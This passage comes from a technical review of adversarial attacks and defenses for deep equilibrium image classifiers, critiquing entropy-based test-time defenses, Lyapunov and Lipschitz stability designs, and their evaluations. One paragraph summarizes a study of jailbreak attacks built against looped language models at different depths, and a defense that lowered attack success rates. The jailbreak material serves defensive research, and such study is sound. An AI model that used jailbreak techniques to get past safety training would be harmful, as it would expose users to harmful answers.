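| Training | Loss computed at | Clean | PGD-10 | AutoAttack | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | Final state | 77.89 | 49.45 | 47.58 | 47.58 |
| PGD-AT | Random state | 78.93 | 48.18 | 48.09 | 48.09 |
| TRADES | Final state | 74.92 | 50.46 | 50.33 | 50.33 |
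| TRADES | Random state | 77.64 | 51.10 | 49.64 | 49.64 |

Yang, Li and colleagues state that the random-state loss improves robustness over the ordinary baselines, but their figures don't support this as a general claim. Worst-case accuracy rose by 0.51 points with PGD-AT but fell by 0.69 with TRADES. With PGD-AT, the loss raised accuracy under AutoAttack and lowered it under PGD-10, while with TRADES it did the opposite.

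These changes in robustness are all small, and the study reports no repeated runs or error bars. An accuracy near 50% on 10,000 test images has a standard error of about half a percentage point, not counting variation between training runs. In the much smaller DEQs of Gurumurthy and colleagues, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 varied by roughly 0.3 to 0.8 points between runs of the same adversarial training. The random-state loss alone seems to have left worst-case robustness about the same.

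The gain in clean accuracy, 1.04 points with PGD-AT and 2.72 with TRADES, looks more reliable, although it also comes from one run per setting. Weaker training attacks may explain part of it. A perturbation aimed at a changing or average target may do less harm to any particular state, and training on weaker attacks usually makes a model more accurate on clean images but less robust. The TRADES result fits this pattern, since AutoAttack overturned 33% of the baseline's correct answers and 36% of the correct answers from the model trained with the random-state loss. Lowering the TRADES penalty weight might have produced much the same trade-off, so a baseline tuned to the same clean accuracy would be a useful control.

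Part of the apparent benefit depends on the choice of attack. Under the standard PGD-10 attack on the final state, the random-state loss improved accuracy from 50.55% to 51.05% with PGD-AT and from 51.92% to 52.67% with TRADES. Under the intermediate-state attacks, it lowered accuracy with PGD-AT by 1.27 points. The accuracy gap between the two kinds of attack therefore grew from 1.10 to 2.87 points, which is unexpected for a method meant to protect the intermediate states. Yang, Li and colleagues also plot robust accuracy during training and find a steady advantage for the random-state loss, but those curves use the final-state attack, so they are better evidence of smooth training than of greater robustness.

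The method seems to affect the trajectory as intended. Yang, Li and colleagues found that the relative difference between the states for clean and attacked images was smaller with the random-state loss than with the TRADES baseline. They attribute the method's superior robustness to this smaller difference. But they show the comparison only for TRADES, where worst-case accuracy was slightly lower with the random-state loss.

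A smaller deviation between clean and attacked states can leave the number of mistakes unchanged. If the head uses only one coordinate of a two-coordinate state and an attack moves both, training could halve the shift in the unused coordinate, reducing the total deviation without changing any prediction. The random-state loss doesn't penalize this deviation. With PGD-AT, it only penalizes incorrect labels for attacked states, and with TRADES, it compares predictions. The strongest model in the study also relied on a second method, which changes the input at test time.

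### Losses at several depths in other networks

The idea of varying where a computation stops was used earlier to train neural ODEs, which are networks whose state changes continuously according to a learned differential equation. *STEER* (Ghosh, Behl and colleagues, 2020) draws the end time at random from an interval around its usual value in each training step, so the model learns to reach its solution by the start of the interval. For one CIFAR-10 image generator, this cut training time from 31.8 to 22.2 hours with almost no change in quality. *Locally Regularized Neural Differential Equations* (2023) instead penalizes the solver's estimated error at a random point on the trajectory. Both methods aim to reduce the solver's computation, not to resist attacks.

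Earlier work had already combined multiple exits with adversarial training in explicit networks. *Triple Wins* (2020) adds side branches to networks such as ResNet so that easy images can exit early, and trains every exit on both clean and attacked images. The DEQ method needs no side branches. *NEO-KD* (2023) points out that an attack on one exit of a multi-exit network also harms the others, because the exits share much of their computation. Its training method therefore includes a term that discourages adversarial examples from transferring between exits. The random-state loss has no such term, even though a DEQ's states all come from the same layer.

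Random depth has since become common in looped transformers, language models that apply the same block of layers several times. The survey *Looped Transformers* (2026) describes training the model Huginn with a number of iterations drawn from a distribution with a mean of 32, and computing the loss after the last iteration. *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (2026) describes drawing a new number of iterations for each training batch. This is close to the DEQ procedure, but without an adversarial attack.

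Training on intermediate states can lower accuracy. In *Training Crossroads for Recurrent Vision Transformers*, Gruszczynski, Olszowiec and colleagues (2026) repeated one transformer block to classify images from CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. A model trained with 12 iterations reached 65.8% accuracy, but this fell to 2.9% when they ran it for 60. They then trained a model with 96 iterations and a loss after every 12. This model reached 63.5% and still had 61.3% after 192 iterations, whereas a model trained with a single loss after 96 iterations reached 67.6%. Accuracy varied by 0.1 to 0.4 points over three runs.

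Here the intermediate losses lowered clean accuracy, unlike in DEQ-Large. The difference may arise because the model with several losses backpropagated through only 12 iterations at a time. The block also receives the image only as its starting state, and the researchers found that DEQ solvers diverged on this block. They did not test robustness to changed pixels, which is a separate property from stability over extra iterations.

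*Consistency Deep Equilibrium Models* (Lin, Ling and colleagues, 2026) also draws random solver states, but uses them to speed up an already trained DEQ. A second network learns to map any state on the original solver's path directly to the equilibrium state, rather than to a label, which makes inference up to 20 times faster. Training such a network to map states on the attacked trajectory to the clean equilibrium would directly penalize the deviation the attack causes, but no one appears to have tried it.

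Changing the architecture can also limit the accumulated difference. In *Rectified Looped Transformer*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) feed each loop a mixture of the current state and the block's latest prediction, instead of the block's output alone. They prove that, under certain assumptions, this keeps the states bounded and reduces the worst-case growth of a disturbance. Their language models were also more robust to perturbed inputs than ordinary looped transformers.

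No one seems to have published a 2025 or 2026 study that trains a DEQ on random intermediate states under attack, or that repeats the 2023 experiment with several runs. The closest recent test concerns jailbreaks, prompts designed to make a language model give harmful answers. Wang, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe at One Loop, Risky at Another*, studied Ouro, a family of looped models that can answer after one, two, three or four passes through the same layers. They built attacks against each of these four settings and tested them on all four.

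Their baseline was direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Averaging the DPO loss over all four depths did not lower the attack success rate. In a model with 1.4 billion parameters, the rate was 21.9%, compared with 21.1% for ordinary DPO. In one with 2.6 billion, it was 45.2%, compared with 44.9%. These models trained on preference data, not attacks, so the parallel with adversarial training is loose, but this is another case where spreading a loss over the iterations did not by itself make the model harder to attack.

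Wang and colleagues point out that an update meant for one depth also changes the others, because they share weights. Their method, SafeBridge, gives the later depths small sets of separate parameters, lets some of them reuse an earlier state, and trains on labels for safe and unsafe answers. It reduced the success rates to 4.6% and 9.9%. In a smaller test, removing the separate parameters raised the rate from 4.4% to 15.4%, and removing the loss based on safety labels raised it to 20.8%. A DEQ can't adopt the separate parameters without giving up its defining equation, because its iterations would then apply different functions and there would be no single f whose fixed point the solver could look for.

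## Reducing prediction entropy along the iteration at test time

The random-state loss changes how a DEQ is trained, while the 2023 study's other method works at test time and does not change the weights. As the solver runs, this method repeatedly alters the image to lower the entropy of the model's prediction.

### Entropy of clean and attacked predictions

For each image, the classification head gives every class j a probability pⱼ. The prediction entropy,

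H = −Σⱼ pⱼ ln pⱼ,

measures how evenly the model spreads these probabilities. With ten classes, it ranges from 0 for complete certainty to ln 10, about 2.30, when every class gets 10%. If one class gets 90% and the others share the rest equally, H is 0.54. The correct label doesn't appear in the formula, so a prediction that gives 90% to the wrong class also has an entropy of 0.54.

Yang, Li and colleagues noticed that attacked images tend to end in states with higher entropy. For one image they plot, entropy falls along the trajectory of the clean version but stays high for the attacked version, which the model misclassifies. Across the 144 intermediate-state attacks, an average of over three quarters of the clean images had lower entropy than their attacked versions, and the smallest share for any attack and model was 69%. The difference was modest, never exceeding 0.21 when averaged over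 all images.

The pattern probably reflects the attacks used more than a general property of adversarial images. Suppose there are two classes and the correct one starts at 90% probability, which gives an entropy of 0.33. An attack that lowers it to 45% flips the decision and raises the entropy to 0.69. A stronger attack that lowers it to 10% brings the entropy back to 0.33. Against an adversarially trained model, a perturbation of 8/255 often moves the image only just past the decision boundary, where entropy is highest. An attacker who looks for confident mistakes can avoid this increase in entropy.

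### Updating the image during the solve

The defense interrupts the solver every T_f iterations to take R gradient steps.

1. Start from z = 0 and the image as received.
2. Run T_f iterations of the solver.
3. Apply the layer to the current state, classify the result and compute its entropy. Change the image by a small gradient step that lowers this entropy, and repeat until R steps are complete.
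4. Recompute the latest state using the altered image.
5. Return to step 2 until the solver has run all its iterations.

Each gradient step in the third stage has the form

x ← Π(x − β ∇ₓ H(h(f(z; x)))),

where h is the head, β is the step size, and Π keeps the image within 8/255 of the one received. The main experiments use T_f = 2, R = 10 and β = 2/255. With eight solver iterations, this means four interruptions and 40 gradient steps per image.

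The attacker may already have moved a pixel by 8/255, so the defense can leave it up to 16/255 from its original value. The defense could also cancel the attack exactly, but it has only the entropy to guide it, not the original image.

Yang, Li and colleagues frame this as a control problem, where changes to the image steer the solver toward a final state with low entropy. However, each gradient in their algorithm treats the current state as a constant and accounts for only the next application of the layer. In the earlier example with two image features, brightening a pixel raised the sum 10p + q by 5 at the fixed point. A single application of the layer reflects only p + q, which falls by 4. A step that makes the next state more certain can therefore make the final state less certain.

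### Greater confidence in the wrong class

Lowering the entropy favours whichever class is already ahead. Write sⱼ for the score that the head gives class j before converting scores to probabilities. A small step that lowers the entropy by changing the scores directly would change each sⱼ in proportion to

pⱼ (ln pⱼ + H).

The negative gradient of the entropy with respect to the logits is always largest for the leading class. With probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, its values are 0.17, −0.05 and −0.12. If the attack has put a wrong class in the lead, the entropy-reducing step widens that lead.

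The defense reduces entropy by changing pixels, and one pixel affects many class scores, so the ranking of the classes can change. The later solver iterations can also change it. If an attack fools the late states but not the early ones, the early updates strengthen the correct class before the attack takes full effect. If an attack fools the early states, the same updates help the attacker.

Yang, Li and colleagues found that, in their TRADES models, the updates lowered prediction entropy on attacked images at every state after the first, with the largest drop at the third. This confirms that the gradient steps reduce entropy as intended, but entropy would also fall if the model became more confident in wrong predictions. Counting how many wrong predictions the updates corrected, and how many correct ones they made wrong, would be more informative.

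### The analogy with dynamical systems

The study also gives a theoretical reason for reducing entropy, which is that dynamical systems with higher entropy have larger Lyapunov exponents and are less stable. A Lyapunov exponent is the average exponential rate at which nearby trajectories separate. For the layer f(z; x) = 0.9z + x, with x fixed, the exponent is ln 0.9, or about −0.11, which is negative, so trajectories converge.

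This theory concerns metric entropy, which differs from the entropy of a prediction. Young warns against confusing the entropy of a dynamical system with other notions of entropy in *Entropy in Dynamical Systems*, the survey on which the argument relies. Metric entropy requires a map and an invariant probability measure, a distribution of states that the map leaves unchanged. To define it, we divide the space of states into regions, draw a starting state from that distribution, and record which region the state visits at each of n iterations. The uncertainty about the whole record, divided by n, approaches a limit as n grows. The metric entropy is the largest such limit over all ways of dividing the space.

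Yang, Li and colleagues identify the regions with the classes and use the classification head's output as the measure. But the measure describes how a population of states is spread over the regions, while the head's output describes the model's uncertainty about a single state. If a classifier assigns probability 1 to the correct class for every image in a balanced test set, each prediction has an entropy of zero, but the final states fall equally into ten regions, and the entropy of that division is 2.30. If a model instead gives the first class 10.9% and every other class 9.9% for every image, each prediction has an entropy of about 2.30, but all the states fall into one region, so the entropy of the division is zero.

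Metric entropy is also a long-run rate, and it is already zero for a well-behaved DEQ. If plain iteration takes every starting state to the same fixed point, the only invariant measure puts all its weight on that point, and the record of regions contains no uncertainty. The head's class prediction may still have high entropy, but lowering it can't reduce the metric entropy further.

Low metric entropy doesn't guarantee stability either. Young explains that metric entropy is in general only a lower bound on the sum of the positive Lyapunov exponents. The two are equal under further conditions, for example when the measure is spread over the space in the same way as ordinary volume. A measure concentrated on the fixed point of the linear layer with a = 1.1 doesn't meet this condition. Its metric entropy is zero, but the Lyapunov exponent is ln 1.1, about +0.10, so nearby states move away.

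The comparison between trajectories also differs. Lyapunov exponents describe trajectories from two nearby starting states under one map, whereas the clean and attacked trajectories start from the same state under two different maps. The link between prediction entropy and stability is therefore an analogy. It may have suggested a useful method, but experiments have to show that the method works.

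### Results on DEQ-Large

The table shows accuracy (%) on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation size of 8/255, without and with the entropy updates. PGD-10 refers to the strongest of the 144 attacks. AutoAttack gave lower accuracy than PGD-10 in every case, so its column also shows the worst-case accuracy.

| Training | Loss computed at | Clean | PGD-10 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | Final state | 77.89 → 77.51 | 49.45 → 51.62 | 47.58 → 49.31 |
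| PGD-AT | Random state | 78.93 → 80.63 | 48.18 → 49.22 | 48.09 → 43.79 |
| TRADES | Final state | 74.92 → 73.80 | 50.46 → 51.41 | 50.33 → 50.52 |
| TRADES | Random state | 77.64 → 78.89 | 51.10 → 55.18 | 49.64 → 51.50 |

The updates raised worst-case accuracy by 1.73 points on the ordinary PGD-AT model but by only 0.19 points, or 19 images out of 10,000, on the ordinary TRADES model. Clean accuracy on the TRADES model also fell by more than a point. These comparisons should be free of training noise because the defense doesn't retrain the model, but they still depend on the attacks being equally strong with and without the defense.

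Combining the updates with the random-state loss under TRADES produced the best model in the study, with a worst-case accuracy of 51.50%, 1.17 points above the baseline with neither method. Under PGD-AT, the same combination produced the worst model, at 43.79%, 3.79 points below the baseline. Yang, Li and colleagues suggest that the TRADES penalty suits their methods better, but they don't explain why the combination lowers accuracy under PGD-AT.

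That failure also shows how much a weak attack can overstate robustness. Under ordinary PGD-10 on the final state, the combined PGD-AT model scored 54.91%, the highest of the four PGD-AT models. The 144 attacks lowered this to 49.22%, and AutoAttack lowered it to 43.79%, the lowest of the four.

In all four settings, the updates widened the gap between accuracy under PGD-10 and accuracy under AutoAttack. For TRADES with the random-state loss, the gap grew from 1.5 to 3.7 points, so more than half of the 4.1-point gain under PGD-10 disappeared under AutoAttack. A static model can also have such a gap, but the widening when the defense is switched on suggests that the defense makes the attacker's optimization harder. Stronger attacks might remove more of the gain.

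### Frequency, number of steps and cost

Yang, Li and colleagues varied T_f and R on the model trained with TRADES and the random-state loss. Each cell gives the lowest accuracy under the PGD-10 attacks in per cent, with the number of images processed per second in brackets. Without the updates, the model scored 51.10% and processed 94.9 images per second.

| | R = 1 | R = 5 | R = 10 | R = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
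| T_f = 1 | 54.67 (32.1) | 54.96 (11.8) | 55.07 (8.6) | 55.03 (6.5) |
| T_f = 2 | 54.15 (42.6) | 55.05 (20.5) | 55.18 (11.7) | 55.23 (7.5) |
| T_f = 4 | 53.39 (48.6) | 54.80 (29.9) | 54.85 (18.6) | 54.85 (12.8) |
| T_f = 8 | 52.85 (49.6) | 52.80 (33.1) | 52.83 (26.6) | 52.81 (17.6) |

The main setting, T_f = 2 and R = 10, makes inference about eight times slower. (One passage of the study gives R = 20 for the main experiments, but the reported 55.18% is for R = 10.) A single gradient step at each interruption provides three quarters of the gain and makes inference only 2.2 times slower. The other nine steps add one point and more than triple the inference time.

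The bottom row is puzzling. With T_f = 8, the only update comes after the eighth iteration. These experiments read the answer from the second-to-last state, and if that is the seventh, it was computed before the update and can't be affected by it. That would explain why R makes no difference, but not why accuracy is about 1.7 points higher than without the updates. Either the code differs from the published description, or part of the measured gain comes from something other than lower entropy, such as a less effective attack.

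### How the study tested the defense

When a defense optimizes during inference, an attacker's change to the image also alters the defense's later updates, so evaluating it correctly requires a gradient that includes this effect. The study's 144 attacks don't differentiate through the updates to the image, so their gradients leave it out.

A common shortcut in such cases is backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the real defense in the forward pass, but in the backward pass replaces the part that is difficult to differentiate with something simple, often the identity function. Yang, Li and colleagues considered BPDA unnecessary because their defense lies entirely within the DEQ's forward pass. They cite a remark about another defense in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal and colleagues, 2022).

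The remark supports a different conclusion. The defense that Croce and colleagues attacked cleans an image by applying a second network several times. They did not use BPDA because they could compute gradients through the whole cleaning process, which makes a stronger attack. When they attacked with these gradients, averaged over the defense's random noise, accuracy fell from the reported 69.71% to 33.7%. The DEQ study also omitted BPDA but did not use the full gradient instead.

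Its transfer tests suggest that the attacks were barely adapted to the defense. With entropy updates on, the TRADES baseline kept 51.58% accuracy on adversarial images made without the updates and 51.41% on images made with them. For the strongest model, the figures were 55.19% and 55.18%, a difference of one image. Yang, Li and colleagues take these results as a sign that each defense is weakest against attacks designed for it. But an attack that made good use of the defense's inner workings should do clearly better than one that ignores them, and Croce and colleagues recommend checking for this.

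The study's APGD attacks used the same incomplete gradients. The strongest model's 67.00% accuracy under Square is also weaker evidence of robustness than it would be for an ordinary classifier. Square relies on the model's scores, which become less informative when a defense pushes nearly every prediction toward certainty.

### The record of similar defenses

*Combating Adversaries with Anti-Adversaries* (2021) describes a closely related method for explicit networks. It adds a layer that changes the image to raise the classifier's confidence in the class it already predicts. Croce and colleagues point out that this leaves the decision almost unchanged, so any gain must come from obstructing the attack. They tested it with RayS, an attack that uses only the predicted label. Accuracy was 66.6% with and without the layer, whereas the original evaluation reported 79.2%.

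They re-tested nine adaptive defenses and found that every original evaluation had overestimated robustness. Five were built on models that were already adversarially trained, like the DEQs here. The table gives their accuracy in per cent on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

| What the defense does | Reported | Re-tested | Same model without it | Inference time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds a neural ODE layer with stable equilibria | 57.76 | 52.2 | 53.9 | 2× |
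| Changes the image to raise the loss summed over all classes | 65.70 | 61.0 | 63.0 | 46× |
| Changes the image to raise confidence in the predicted class | 79.2 | 66.6 | 66.6 | 8× |
| Changes the image so that a detector takes it for a clean one | 52.65 | 43.8 | 49.3 | 40× |
| Changes the image to lower a self-supervised loss | 63.83 | 58.4 | 59.4 | 407× |

None of the five improved on the underlying model, and four made it less robust. Unlike those five, the entropy updates act on an unfinished computation, so these results don't prove that the updates fail. But they make a gain of one or two points, measured without an end-to-end attack, hard to trust.

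Test-time entropy reduction has also been through this cycle. Wang, Ju and colleagues (2021) introduced DENT in *Fighting Gradients with Gradients*. It lowers prediction entropy by adjusting a small set of the network's normalization parameters for each batch or image. They reasoned that attacks push predictions across decision boundaries, while reducing entropy pushes predictions away from those boundaries. They reported gains of more than 20 points under AutoAttack, including a rise from 59.5% to 82.3% for one adversarially trained model.

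Chen, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks Learned by Transduction*, then attacked DENT with images that the model misclassified with high confidence. For each image, they ran PGD 14 times for 100 steps, with different starting points and target classes, and kept the result to which the model gave the highest probability for a wrong class. Lowering the entropy of such a prediction tends to reinforce the mistake. On the same base model, tested on 1,000 images, accuracy was 57.3% without DENT, 80.1% with DENT under AutoAttack, and 58.4% with DENT under the new attack. Across seven base models, DENT's effect on accuracy under the new attack ranged from a loss of 0.6 points to a gain of 2.4.

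The successful attack didn't need gradients through DENT, because Chen and colleagues made the images against the unprotected model and then passed them to the protected one. The same test would be easy to run on the DEQ defense. The DEQ study used PGD attacks of only ten steps and didn't select adversarial images for confidence in the wrong class.

### An end-to-end attack

No one appears to have published an attack aimed at the DEQ defense. Sato and Iiduka list the 2023 study in their overview of DEQ robustness research, but they list no later test of it. *How Robust Are Energy-Based Models Trained With Equilibrium Propagation?* mentions the defense only as one of the techniques researchers combine with DEQs to make them robust.

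A decisive attack would differentiate the entire defended prediction with respect to the input pixels. It would store the solver iterations, image updates and recomputed states, compute the loss at the state used for the prediction, and backpropagate through all the stored steps. This requires second derivatives because each entropy step turns x into x − β∇H(x). The derivative of that step is I − β∇²H(x), where ∇²H is the Hessian of the entropy. Treating the step as a constant shift drops the second term.

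The missing term matters most near a decision boundary. With two classes, let s be the difference between their scores. The entropy peaks at s = 0, and a gradient step of size η, taken on s itself to lower the entropy, multiplies a small s by about 1 + η/4. With η = 0.4, ten steps magnify s about 2.6 times. If an attacker pushes s slightly past zero, the defense can therefore make the wrong prediction more confident, and the shortcut gradient omits this effect.

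*TARO* (2026) documents the same problem in CLIPure, a defense that purifies images by optimizing them at test time. When an evaluation ignores how the inner gradients depend on the input, the attack uses an incomplete gradient and the defense looks stronger than it is. Restoring the dependence corrects the evaluation. *TARO* adds that test-time optimization can still be effective, but its robustness has to hold up under the complete gradient.

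The attack is feasible for a DEQ of this size. At 11.7 images per second, the defended forward passes for 100 attack steps on 1,000 images would take about 2.4 hours on one GPU. The backward passes would probably take several times longer, and memory would limit the batch size. The projection Π blocks the gradient for pixels that have reached their limit, and the second derivatives vanish if the code uses only the sign of each entropy gradient, as PGD usually does. These operations still need approximation, for which BPDA would be appropriate.

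The attack should use APGD with several losses and restarts, including a loss that rewards confident mistakes. RayS would add a check that needs neither gradients nor scores. An image should count as robust only if it survives all of these attacks and the attack transferred from the undefended model. The same weights without the updates should face equally strong attacks. The best model in the study currently scores 51.50% with the updates and 49.64% without them.

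## Stability constraints: Lyapunov functions and Lipschitz bounds

Some researchers have used dynamical systems theory to build stability into the DEQ's architecture instead of relying on training alone. The attractor argument failed because an attacker can move the fixed point itself, even when the DEQ settles there reliably. The value of these designs therefore depends on which disturbance their guarantees cover.

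### Lyapunov stability

A fixed point is Lyapunov stable if a system that starts close enough to it stays close to it, as a marble does at the bottom of a bowl. It is exponentially stable if the system also returns to it at an exponential rate or faster.

Lyapunov's method can prove stability without calculating the motion. It uses a function V, similar to energy, that is smallest at the fixed point and falls along every path. If the system moves according to dz/dt = F(z), then V changes at the rate ∇V(z)ᵀF(z). The fixed point is exponentially stable if V grows roughly like the squared distance from it and

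∇V(z)ᵀF(z) ≤ −c V(z) for some c > 0.

For a DEQ, F(z) = f(z; x) − z, which is zero at the fixed point. With the linear layer f(z; x) = 0.9z + x, the function V(z) = (z − 10x)² falls at a rate of 0.2V, so the condition holds with c = 0.2. The fixed point is exponentially stable, but a change in x still moves it by ten times that change, because Lyapunov stability concerns disturbances to the starting state with x held constant.

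### The Lyapunov-stable DEQ

*Lyapunov-Stable Deep Equilibrium Models* (Chu, Wei and colleagues, 2024) applies this theory to an image classifier called LyaDEQ. An explicit network, which is a ResNet-20 for colour images and a single layer for MNIST, first reduces the image to 64 numbers, or 128 for CIFAR-100. A small DEQ takes these numbers as input and uses Anderson acceleration to search for the fixed point z*. The stability module comes next, followed by an orthogonal fully connected layer.

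The module learns V with a small network g that is convex by construction:

V(z) = σ(g(z) − g(0)) + ‖z‖²,

where σ is a smooth version of ReLU. It then computes φ = ∇VᵀF + cV, which is positive when F violates the stability condition. In that case, the module replaces F with

F̂ = F − ∇V · φ / ‖∇V‖².

This subtracts just enough of the gradient to make V fall at exactly the rate cV.

Chu and colleagues added the orthogonal layer to move apart the stable fixed points of different classes, which may otherwise lie close together and have only small stable neighbourhoods. However, if the layer's weights form an orthogonal matrix, as the name implies, it can rotate or reflect the points but can't increase the distance between them. Any extra separation must come from how the other layers adapt during training.

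### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee covers a change in the starting state of the modified dynamics, with the image held fixed. An attacker changes the image, which changes the ResNet-20's output and moves the DEQ's fixed point before the stability module runs. The design doesn't bound either change. It also leaves f unrestricted, so it doesn't ensure that the DEQ's solver converges.

Chu and colleagues argue that an attack fails if the perturbed fixed point stays within the stable neighbourhood of the clean one. But a state in that neighbourhood returns to the clean fixed point only under the dynamics for the clean image, and the network receives only the attacked image, which produces different dynamics.

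The published formula also places the minimum of V at z = 0 for every image, instead of at that image's fixed point, so the stability condition drives every state toward zero. A nonzero z* can't be a fixed point of the modified dynamics, because F̂ would be zero there, but the stability condition requires V to decrease. The theorem therefore guarantees the stability of the zero state, which contains no information about the image.

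The network applies the module only once, at z*, and never runs these dynamics to their end. At an exact fixed point F is zero, so the module's output is −cV∇V/‖∇V‖². In the simplest case, where V(z) = ‖z‖², this equals −(c/2)z*, so the module only rescales the fixed point and reverses its sign, along with any shift caused by an attack. A learned V gives a more complicated function of z*, but still no bound on the effect of changing the image.

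### Results with and without adversarial training

LyaDEQ has no guarantee against changes to the image, so the case for it depends on its measured robustness. Chu and colleagues tested it on MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. They attacked it with PGD and I-FGSM, which is essentially PGD without a random starting point. The ℓ∞ limits ranged from 2/255 to 8/255, with two attack steps at the smallest limit and ten at the largest. The table gives the accuracy, in per cent, of models trained without attacks and tested against PGD at 8/255.

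| Data | DEQ, clean | DEQ, PGD | LyaDEQ, clean | LyaDEQ, PGD | LyaDEQ without orthogonal layer, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 96.99 | 45.23 | 96.59 | 50.35 | 23.23 |
| SVHN | 95.37 | 51.22 | 95.21 | 70.47 | 65.60 |
| CIFAR-10 | 87.71 | 11.12 | 87.87 | 43.96 | 46.12 |
| CIFAR-100 | 61.23 | 3.10 | 61.30 | 19.55 | 18.18 |

LyaDEQ outperformed the plain DEQ on every dataset, by 33 points on CIFAR-10. Adding the orthogonal layer to LyaDEQ raised accuracy by 27 points on MNIST but lowered it by two on CIFAR-10. When Chu and colleagues added the layer to a plain DEQ on MNIST, accuracy under PGD fell from 45.23% to 29.53%.

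The study also combined LyaDEQ with adversarial training on CIFAR-10. At a perturbation size of 8/255, the PGD-AT model had 60.23% accuracy under PGD and 60.08% under I-FGSM. The TRADES model had 48.33% under PGD and 72.42% under I-FGSM. The study doesn't report clean accuracy for these models. It also doesn't include an adversarially trained DEQ without the Lyapunov module, so the module's contribution is unknown.

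The attacks seem to have been failing. On CIFAR-10, PGD at 2/255 lowered LyaDEQ's accuracy from 87.87% to 45.04%, but raising the limit to 8/255 lowered it by only one more point. Chu and colleagues interpret this as insensitivity to attack size. But a network that misclassifies more than half of its inputs after a change of 2/255 is clearly sensitive, and a working attack should do much more damage at four times the limit. Without the orthogonal layer, accuracy under I-FGSM even rose slightly, from 43.80% at 2/255 to 43.99% at 4/255, although the larger limit allows every perturbation that the smaller one does.

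The TRADES result is also suspicious, because a random starting point shouldn't make a 24-point difference. An undefended WideResNet kept 35.11% accuracy under the same PGD attack at 8/255. Ordinary training usually leaves a network with almost no accuracy at that limit, and the clean-trained DEQ-Large fell to 0%. The weakness may lie partly in the attack or the shared test setup, not only in LyaDEQ's gradients. The plain DEQ on MNIST shows a similar plateau, with 45.98% at 2/255 and 45.23% at 8/255.

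Chu and colleagues don't explain how the attack gradients pass through the solver, so it is unclear whether the attacks differentiated through the whole model. They also didn't attack intermediate states or use a query-only attack such as Square. Raising the perturbation limit to 128/255 would be a simple check, because an attacker could then turn every image into the same uniform grey. If accuracy on CIFAR-10 stayed well above the 10% expected by chance, the attack would be broken.

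Croce and colleagues re-tested a related defense, a neural ODE layer with stable equilibria, and found that it made the underlying model slightly less robust, which gives further reason for doubt.

### The Lipschitz multiscale DEQ

Sato and Iiduka restrict the layer f itself, mainly to make DEQs faster. Their Lipschitz multiscale DEQ keeps the multiscale DEQ's general structure but changes its parts so that the layer can be a contraction in the state. When it is, each image has exactly one fixed point, and plain iteration converges to it from any starting state.

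The layer's Lipschitz constant is at most the product of the constants of its successive blocks, so a single steep operation can ruin the bound. These are the main changes:

| Part | Ordinary version | Lipschitz version | Bound on the Lipschitz constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalization | Subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation | Only subtracts the mean | Falls from about 316 to 1 |
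| Activation | ReLU | ReLU with slope a, at most 1 | Falls from 1 to a |
| Convolution | Unrestricted weights | Projects the weights after each optimizer step | At most a chosen value c |
| Residual connection | z + g(z) | (1 − α)z + αg(z) | Falls from 1 + L_g to 1 − α + αL_g |

L_g is the Lipschitz constant of g. The value 316 is a worst case, which occurs when a group of features has almost no variation, so normalization divides by a number close to zero. The last row's convex combination keeps part of the old state and adds only part of the update.

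Sato and Iiduka also changed how the model mixes feature maps. In a model with four resolutions, enlarging a map by copying its values can increase its norm up to eightfold, so they used a weighted average that gives less weight to maps that need more enlargement.

With the other settings fixed, the activation slope controlled the bound L for the whole layer. Slopes of 0.1, 0.4 and 1.0 gave L = 0.03, 1.0 and 14.43. The table shows the results on clean CIFAR-10 images for models with 10 million parameters.

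| Model | Accuracy (%) | Solver iterations at test time | Training speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary multiscale DEQ | 93.23 | 18.0 | 1× |
| With Jacobian regularization | 91.86 | 7.0 | 2.22× |
| Lipschitz, L = 14.43 | 93.73 | 15.5 | 1.28× |
| Lipschitz, L = 1.0 | 91.44 | 4.8 | 3.33× |
| Lipschitz, L = 0.03 | 90.47 | 2.0 | 4.75× |

The setting with the largest speed-up, 4.75 times, loses 2.76 points of accuracy. It is also the only one in the table with L clearly below 1, as the guarantee requires. With L = 0.03, two plain iterations from zero leave an error of at most 0.1% of the fixed point's norm. The model is therefore practically a shallow network that applies the same layer twice, and it loses most of the depth that a DEQ is meant to provide.

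The experiments don't follow the theory exactly. As expected, restoring the division by the standard deviation brought the solver back to 18 iterations, which removed the whole speed-up. But removing the limit on the convolutions raised accuracy from 91.44% to 91.94% and slightly increased the speed-up, from 3.33 to 3.42 times, even though the model lost its guarantee.

On ImageNet, a model with L = 0.794 reached 62.86% accuracy and trained 1.15 times as fast as the ordinary model, which reached 61.83%. The cap of 14 iterations probably limited the ordinary model, because its solver reached the cap every time.

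### What contraction would change in adversarial training

Sato and Iiduka didn't attack their models, and no one appears to have published an adversarially trained version. In the exact-gradient DEQ-Large with low iteration caps, training seems to have lowered the loss by destroying the fixed point. Contraction would prevent this, because the weight projection enforces the bound on L regardless of the training loss, and the bound holds for every image, attacked or clean.

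The backward solve would benefit too, because its Lipschitz constant is never larger than that of the forward solve. With enough iterations, the exact gradient would be accurate. The convergence theorem applies only to plain iteration, and Sato and Iiduka used Anderson acceleration, but their solver converged quickly in experiments. Faster solves would be especially useful in adversarial training, which requires many solves.

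Contraction would not limit the effect of changing the image. Sato and Iiduka leave the image out of their calculation because they need only the Lipschitz constant for the state. As with Jacobian regularization, a layer can converge faster while an attacker can still move its fixed point just as far. Contraction limits how much a disturbance builds up over the iterations, but adversarial training would still have to reduce the disturbance that enters at each iteration.

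An accurate gradient doesn't guarantee a strong attack, so a contractive model would still need Square and the other checks. The contractivity constraint might also lower robust accuracy, because DEQs tend to need more iterations as training proceeds and a strong contraction prevents them from using that extra depth.

### Guarantees that cover the image

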